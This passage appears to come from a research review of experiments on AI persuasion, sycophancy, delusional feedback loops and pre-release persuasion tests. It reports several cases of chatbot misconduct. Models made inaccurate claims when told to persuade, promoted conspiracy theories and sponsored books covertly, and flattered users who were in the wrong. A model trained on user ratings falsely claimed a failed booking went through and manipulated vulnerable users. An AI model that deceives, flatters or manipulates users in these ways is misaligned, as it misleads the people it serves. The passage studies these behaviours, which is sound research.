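Another result is harder to explain by the number of claims. Coaching led debaters to make 54% more claims, or about 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI still made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. Debaters may choose better claims, or each claim may persuade more when there are fewer of them.

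The handicap also gave people more time to think of objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people contradicted an AI persuader in 29.2% of conversations and a human one in 38.9%. The true gap could be smaller, because the AI figure pools four experiments, the human figure comes from only one of them, and the labelling of disagreement was only moderately reliable. The gap might arise because someone who receives 300 words at once can dispute one point and leave the rest unchallenged.

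Psychological theory predicts that the change in people's beliefs would fade quickly if they had accepted the AI's claims without much scrutiny. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had kept 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for the human persuaders. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it left people no time to object. A better test would vary speed and length separately, for example by sending full-length replies after as long a delay as a human would take.

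### What happens to accuracy

When chatbots are pushed to make more claims, those claims tend to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That release was more persuasive than the August 2024 one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

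False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. A large Llama model told to make things up made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks more like a by-product, perhaps because the model ran out of well-supported claims and kept making others. It is also at least partly avoidable, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same.

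The loss of accuracy matters because people rarely notice it. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the other person felt lied to. Errors can also be more common on one side of a debate. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

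Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can spread false beliefs as easily as it can correct them. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. They let the chatbot lie. With ordinary GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version with its safeguards removed gave similar results, which suggests that the safeguards did little here. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial. Large changes, however, were more often towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory when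 the chatbot argued against it, while 7% moved that far towards one when it argued in favour.

The researchers then added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The effect of arguing against one fell from 12.9 points to 11.0, a difference that could be due to chance. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

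The instruction didn't remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead with true statements. It can report that a government once ran secret experiments and leave out how those experiments differ from the theory under discussion. This is called paltering, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only one of four newer models in the last experiment that behaved as if it already had such an instruction. When asked to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude and more than 80% for Gemini and Grok. The models had permission to invent evidence, so these results are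 a poor guide to how often they make things up in ordinary use. The results do show that a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote such theories.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants whose chatbot had promoted a theory learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But this correction came within minutes and covered exactly the claims each person had read. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to know that the person had been misled, and about what.

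### Sponsored books

Persuasive chatbots have an obvious commercial use. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers then asked participants whether the service had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. They scored each answer by the share of the named books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed nothing.

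| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

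Choosing at random would give 20%, so position on the page made little difference, while a chatbot told to sell made a large one. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade reported any bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, it sold somewhat less, but even fewer people noticed the promotion.

Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The drop was just as large for people who had seen the labels all along. Most people stood by their choice, but the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than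 the rest on average. A shop that promoted its most profitable products might leave customers worse off.

The labels made no significant difference to what people bought, but a warning can work in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, that a warning before the conversation cut the chatbot's effect by about 46%. *Just the Facts* told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them, but this did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference. A warning may also make people examine the arguments more closely, and arguments against a conspiracy theory may hold up better than one-sided political ones.

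### Do people act on it, and does it last?

Campaigns and charities want people to act, as well as change their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a chatbot spend about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The signatures were real, though signing took little effort.

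The chatbot versions that people said taught them the most also changed their opinions the most, but were no better than the others at getting them to sign. Relying on facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2, and mixing all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Even the weakest strategy worked fairly well, so the researchers suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act is getting them to talk to the chatbot, which may be much harder without paying them.

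In another part of the contest with human experts, canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to win donations for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, so information about the results of an action can lead people to take it. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, and a smaller part came from people who would otherwise have given nothing.

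When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI's effect on policy views had shrunk to 1.9 points but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect on those views had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 conspiracy experiment, where the whole effect lasted for two months. The studies used different models, participants and follow-up periods, so the comparison is loose. One possible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing about taxes and immigration from all sides after the conversation ends, while few hear anything more about the moon landing. In all of these experiments, people talked to the chatbot once or a few times. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect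 that would otherwise fade, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

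## Do chatbots change beliefs when no one asked them to?

Chatbots can change beliefs without being told to persuade, but the evidence is more mixed than it is for chatbots told to argue for one side. A chatbot may agree too readily with what a user already thinks, lean to one side when answering a neutral question, or build on a user's mistaken idea over months of conversation. Researchers have run randomised experiments on the first two, but for long conversations they mostly have to rely on chat logs.

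### Agreement with the user

Many people ask chatbots for advice about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 leading models took the side of the person asking. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

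Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do, or to one that disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. There, it made no detectable difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human had written it.

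Nobody in these experiments talked to a neutral chatbot or skipped the conversation, so the difference may have arisen because the agreeable version convinced people that they were right or because the disapproving one made them reconsider. A neutral version would have been hard to build, since readers often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views or one told to challenge them (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). The validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. The ordinary chatbot had no effect on political attitudes (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*).

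### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot's agreement can mislead users even when vanity doesn't stop them from thinking. Their model assumes a user who weighs evidence perfectly but doesn't realise that the chatbot chose the evidence to fit what she said.

Suppose Ruth wonders whether a congestion charge hurts city-centre shops. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that either the charge is harmful and three-quarters of shops lose trade, or it is harmless and only a quarter do. The rest gain trade. Ruth thinks the charge is 60% likely to be harmful, so her odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In fact it is harmless. She tells a chatbot her hunch and asks for some examples.

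A shop that lost trade is three times as likely to turn up if the charge is harmful (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so each one should triple Ruth's odds. Each shop that gained should divide them by three. If the chatbot picks real shops at random, a typical four will include one that lost trade and three that gained:

1.5 × 3 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.17, or a probability of 14%.

If it picks shops to match her hunch, a typical four will include three that lost trade and one that gained:

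1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 13.5, or a probability of 93%.

Every shop in the second list is real, and Ruth's sums are correct. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot would have picked the same shops whatever she had said. If she had known that it picked shops to match her hunch, she would have learned nothing from the list and stayed at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such changes can cancel out exactly across many users. Take 100 people who start with Ruth's beliefs, and suppose 60 of them tell the chatbot that the charge is harmful and 40 that it is harmless. Each gets one matching example. Then 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 hear about a shop that lost trade, and their confidence that the charge is harmful rises to 82%. The other 45 people drop to 33%. The average is

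0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 33% ≈ 60%,

exactly where it began. With enough examples, about 60 people become almost certain that the charge is harmful and 40 almost certain that it isn't, whatever is really happening to the shops.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a guessing game. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, showed players the numbers 2, 4, 6, and they had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, players rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw another sequence. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose these new sequences.

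| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked, with no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Another version was told to flatter players but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its players found the rule, so the choice of examples may hinder players more than the flattery does. Players who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16.1% did), but that can't explain the gap in confidence. Even if everyone who left had become 100 points more confident, the group's average would still have fallen by more than 30 points.

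The game is a severe test, however, because most people guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and any sequence that fits their guess also fits the true rule. Players also had no other source of evidence, whereas Ruth could ask a shopkeeper in town.

### Biased advice can still be informative

Conlon and Schwardmann studied a much wider range of choices in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each of their 1,500 participants faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much money to give away and whether to support a policy. People first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

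The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together after talking to it than similar people who had no conversation. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

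Much of the difference between this result and the guessing game's comes from the comparison group. Batista and Griffiths compared selected evidence with random evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Ruth may learn more from a biased adviser than from no adviser, but less than from a candid one. The ordinary chatbot mentioned points on the other side, and people's choices moved closer together when it mentioned more of them.

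Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leaning more than others did. If they are right, sycophancy does the most harm when it exceeds what users expect, for example just after an update.

Smaller experiments suggest the same thing but provide only weak evidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree even when the user was wrong. They found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, although people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those given the ordinary version. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily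 have missed a modest effect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied only 83 people. Those who used a chatbot that opposed their views to prepare for a discussion changed their opinions more than those whose chatbot supported them.

### Slant in answers and writing help

A chatbot can also influence Ruth on a subject where she has no opinion for it to agree with. In an experiment described in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the information favoured or opposed this system, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Slanted information strongly affected people's views, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker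 among people who already knew something about ranked-choice voting.

A slanted AI assistant can change people's opinions even when they aren't looking for information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by independent readers, and shifted the writers' own opinions, as measured by a survey afterwards.

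Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated the test with 2,582 people and an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the 1,097 people in the second of the two experiments gave their views weeks before writing about one of four issues. That gap makes it less likely that people simply remembered and repeated their first answer. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, and warnings about possible bias did little to reduce it, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

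Scientific American reports that attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text. This is weaker evidence than the overall result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But it fits the findings of *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them took up much of the effort that people would otherwise have spent coming up with ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they didn't notice the influence.

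In all of these experiments, the researchers introduced the slant themselves. The results show how an unexpected slant affects people, but not how often ordinary products are slanted or by how much.

Tests of unmodified chatbots are more reassuring. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote. Their paper, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, also reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,147 people to research political questions with a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale,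 before and after researching two of the four subjects.

Research increased the gap between people's ratings of true and false statements by 0.26 points. This increase differed by 0.02 points between the chatbot and the search engine, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Research also made people's political opinions somewhat more progressive, by a similar amount whether they used the chatbot or the search engine.

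In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to flatter its users or to persuade them, and again found no detectable difference in what people believed. This seems to conflict with the large effects found elsewhere when chatbots were told to persuade. The conflict may arise partly because the persuasive chatbot in this trial argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects on average knowledge could cancel out.

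Other experiments also found that chatbots can inform people about politics. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found, in two nationally representative American samples, that people learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, and about as much as with Google Search. Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot, and gave others the guide itself. The chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence.

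These are good reasons to doubt that chatbots generally leave voters misinformed. They are weaker evidence about whether chatbots change opinions, because a chatbot can state every fact correctly and still give more space to one side. The British trial also used short sessions with a few older models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that the results may change with newer models.

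### Mutual reinforcement over long conversations

After weeks or months of talking to a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have made a revolutionary scientific discovery or brought the chatbot to life. Psychologists suspect a loop in which the user proposes an idea, the chatbot endorses it, and the user returns with a bolder version.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a loop with a user who, like Ruth in the example about shops, updates her beliefs perfectly. She could still become dangerously confident in a false idea. This remained true when the chatbot could not make false claims, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. Knowing this helps her less than it might seem to, because she still has to guess which answers are honest. The simulation shows that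 a spiral is possible, but it doesn't measure how often spirals happen.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of them belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. An AI system labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as doing so.

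The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. They estimated the initial strength of this effect and its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half.

| Whose message influences whose | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1% |
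| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 8% |
| User's on the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot's own | 1.25 | 2.52 | 44% |

A strength of 1.25 on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 3.5 at first. Users initially influenced chatbots far more strongly than chatbots influenced them, but users' influence faded so quickly that the chatbots' influence was stronger after about two turns.

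These half-lives are short, so one message can't explain a delusion that lasts for months. But the influence can build up when the next delusional message arrives before the last one's effect wears off. Averaged over whole conversations, the chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest of the four, probably because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. If it has already called Ruth's traffic theory a historic breakthrough, that claim is part of the text it uses to generate its next reply.

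The model fitted the logs much better when it included chatbots' influence on users. But this result, known as Granger causality, means only that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write next, which doesn't establish that they caused it. For example, a man who has hardly slept for days might begin to suspect that passing cars are sending him signals. He hints at this, the chatbot states the idea explicitly, and he agrees in his next message. The chatbot's message predicts his, but he might have written the same thing to a friend or in a diary. The logs don't record his sleep or what he would have believed without the chatbot.

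People joined the support group because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't show how many users have similar conversations without being harmed. The labelling may also exaggerate the links between messages. The AI system read the three previous messages before labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have led it to label the user's ambiguous answer as delusional too.

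Mehta and colleagues note that the decisive experiment, assigning people to chatbots that encourage delusions, would be unethical, but researchers can safely test milder versions of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased algorithm's answer. People changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the algorithm also made people's own judgements more biased. This supports the half of the loop in which AI influences people, but a quick judgement about faces is very different from a belief central to someone's life.

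### How training on approval can reward influence

Training can produce these effects even if nobody intends them. Post-training already favours the kinds of answers raters like, and a developer can continue it after release using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's replies. Users rate the current version, the developer adjusts the model towards the replies they liked, and users then rate the adjusted model.

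A user's rating of a chatbot's answer depends partly on the answer's quality, but also on her mood, her beliefs and what she can check, all of which the answer can affect. If she gives a thumbs-up because the chatbot talked her out of her doubts, the developer receives the same signal as if the chatbot had answered her question well.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, it claimed that the booking had gone through,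 or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers also ran a test in which only 2% of the users were likely to reward harmful replies. These users had background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and treated almost everyone else properly.

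A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest reply earns a thumbs-up from 70% of all users, while a flattering one earns it from 95% of the vulnerable 2% and 40% of the rest. Honesty with everyone earns 70%, and flattery for everyone earns about 41%. But flattering only the vulnerable earns

0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%.

The gain is tiny on average, but it is 25 points in the conversations where it occurs. Training can pick it up if those users write in a recognisable way.

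The experiment shows that such training can reward manipulation, but not that this has happened in a real product. Simulated users gave the ratings, and the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited.

Later studies tested whether real people reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people found the accuracy-first version less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary one, although it gave up a correct answer under pressure far less often. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave higher ratings to real conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that risked distorting their beliefs or actions.

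People don't always rate a more sycophantic chatbot higher. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary chatbot and the two they had made more sycophantic. In the experiment on 30 decisions, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. People seem to mark a chatbot down for disagreeing with them but don't seem to want endless praise. If so, training on their ratings would discourage candid disagreement without necessarily making each new model more flattering. Such training can still make a model too sycophantic, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. Average ratings are also a poor guide to the effect on a small group like the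 2% in the simulation.

Training models for user approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated hunch as a request for supporting examples, or may agree because agreement is a coherent continuation of what the user wrote. If so, removing user ratings from training would not eliminate sycophancy.

Williams and colleagues only partly prevented the problem. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the model had before training.

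## What is tested before a model is released?

Before releasing a model, developers can check whether it agrees to persuade people, watch it talk to simulated users, or measure its effect on human participants. Most published tests assign the model a side to argue. They give a fair idea of how someone could use the model to persuade people deliberately, but much less idea of how it would influence a user like Ruth, who only asks it a question.

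### Asking a model to persuade

The easiest test to run is to tell a model to persuade someone and see whether it tries. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, released one such test, the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, in August 2025. Researchers tell the model to persuade a user of a claim, then show it a message from a user who disagrees. The claims range from harmless ones (cake is better than pie) to calls to join a terrorist group. The score is the share of cases in which the model tries to persuade the user, however weak its argument.

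The test exposed a gap in safety training. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. In the August 2025 results, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for nearly every conspiracy theory and controversial opinion they were given. Even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

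*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful cases, although they still agreed to argue for most conspiracy theories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every clearly harmful request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

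Gemini's score depended heavily on the settings. The original instructions described a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the clearly harmful claims fell to 75%. The rate was about 90% when the model reasoned little before answering and about 25% when it reasoned a lot, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero either way. Kowal and colleagues also found that the rate rose and fell across Gemini Pro releases over the past year, with no overall trend. A good score for one release is therefore weak evidence about the next.

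This kind of test can catch a model that would help recruit terrorists, but it doesn't measure whether the model would convince anyone. It also has little bearing on Ruth's congestion charge, because it is reasonable to ask for the case against a council policy, and a model that refused would only be less useful.

### Conversations with simulated users

Developers can test how a model behaves when the user pushes back, which a single reply doesn't show, by having a second language model play the user. They often have a third model read the transcript and mark any manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their experiments with people, giving the simulated participants personas that combined high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to advice. These conversations cost little, and developers can test the model more aggressively than would be ethical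 with real people.

Results from simulated users carry over to real ones only if the two behave alike. The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, compared with 30.3% in conversations with people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants probably behaved differently in conversation from the real ones.

Developers might also ask a language model how much a conversation would change someone's mind. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how accurate such predictions are. In their study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as getting the person to put more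 money into risky investments. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave four language models each transcript and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. Even at 0.46, the predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Participants' ratings moved up or down by just under 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have been off by that much. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, was off by 14.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 by 16.6. Telling the models about each person's background and personality made little difference.

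The models were better at predicting the average change across everyone, with errors ranging from 1.6 points too low to 2.8 points too high. That may be good enough to spot a chatbot that moves people by 10 points, but not to compare two releases that differ by 3. Newer models may predict better than these, which came out in 2024 and 2025. But these models read what real people had written, while a simulated user also has to invent what a person would say, which is probably harder.

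Shen and colleagues also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion in text. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only one, a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was only 0.14. Most of the methods are meant to find manipulative wording, and they may still do that well, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many people the wording will sway.

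### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Experiments with human participants measure efficacy directly. The study by Akbulut and colleagues, discussed earlier, describes in detail how one developer runs them. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with 838 to 1,362 people in each experiment.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group read six flip cards that favoured one side. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal in both groups and was also instructed to use manipulative tactics in one of them.

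In the policy experiments, participants considered a national issue, such as whether India should replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. Afterwards they could sign a petition, or donate some of their bonus of about £3 to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary £1,000 or a similar sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small bonus on that split, believing they might double it or lose half. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but riskier, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented.

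| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched main fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The rows about switching include only people who started on the opposite side from the one promoted to them. Among the outcomes involving money, only the finance result was statistically significant. People staked their bonus on the division they had chosen, so the chatbot may have made them more confident in their choice without persuading them to adopt the division it favored.

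Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's large lead over the cards in finance may have arisen because people could ask it about technical details, which the cards couldn't explain. If so, an even-handed chatbot might also have made people more confident, but the study can't show by how much, because no human participant talked to one.

In the health experiments, people found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than in the others. The researchers suspect that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The unusually persuasive cards may also have contributed. A developer who had tested the model only on health would have greatly underestimated how much it could influence people's views on investments.

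### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

In the policy conversations, instructing the chatbot to use manipulative tactics raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The most likely reason is that both versions were already making a full case for their side. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. If facts and arguments account for most of the persuasion, an appeal to guilt won't add much. Some tactics may also backfire, as appeals to fear and guilt seemed to, so a model that uses all of them may gain little overall. A simple count also gives the same weight to one remark about a looming deadline as to a determined effort to frighten someone.

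Errors in the count may also have hidden part of the relationship. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. The model was right on 94.8% of clear examples, but it matched human labellers on only 57.3% of a set of harder cases. People also find these cases difficult. On a small sample of them, experts agreed with ordinary labellers no more often than by chance, and with the language model only slightly more often.

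In the health experiments, by contrast, 55% of people switched supplements after talking to the version told to use manipulative tactics, compared with 41% for the version with only a hidden goal. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so these results don't establish that manipulation works better on health. Participants also rated the version told to use tactics as more knowledgeable and more helpful, which may explain why more of them switched. The study does support the narrower conclusion that counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Measuring only the effect is also inadequate, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone can still wrong them.

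### What a model does when it has no side to argue for

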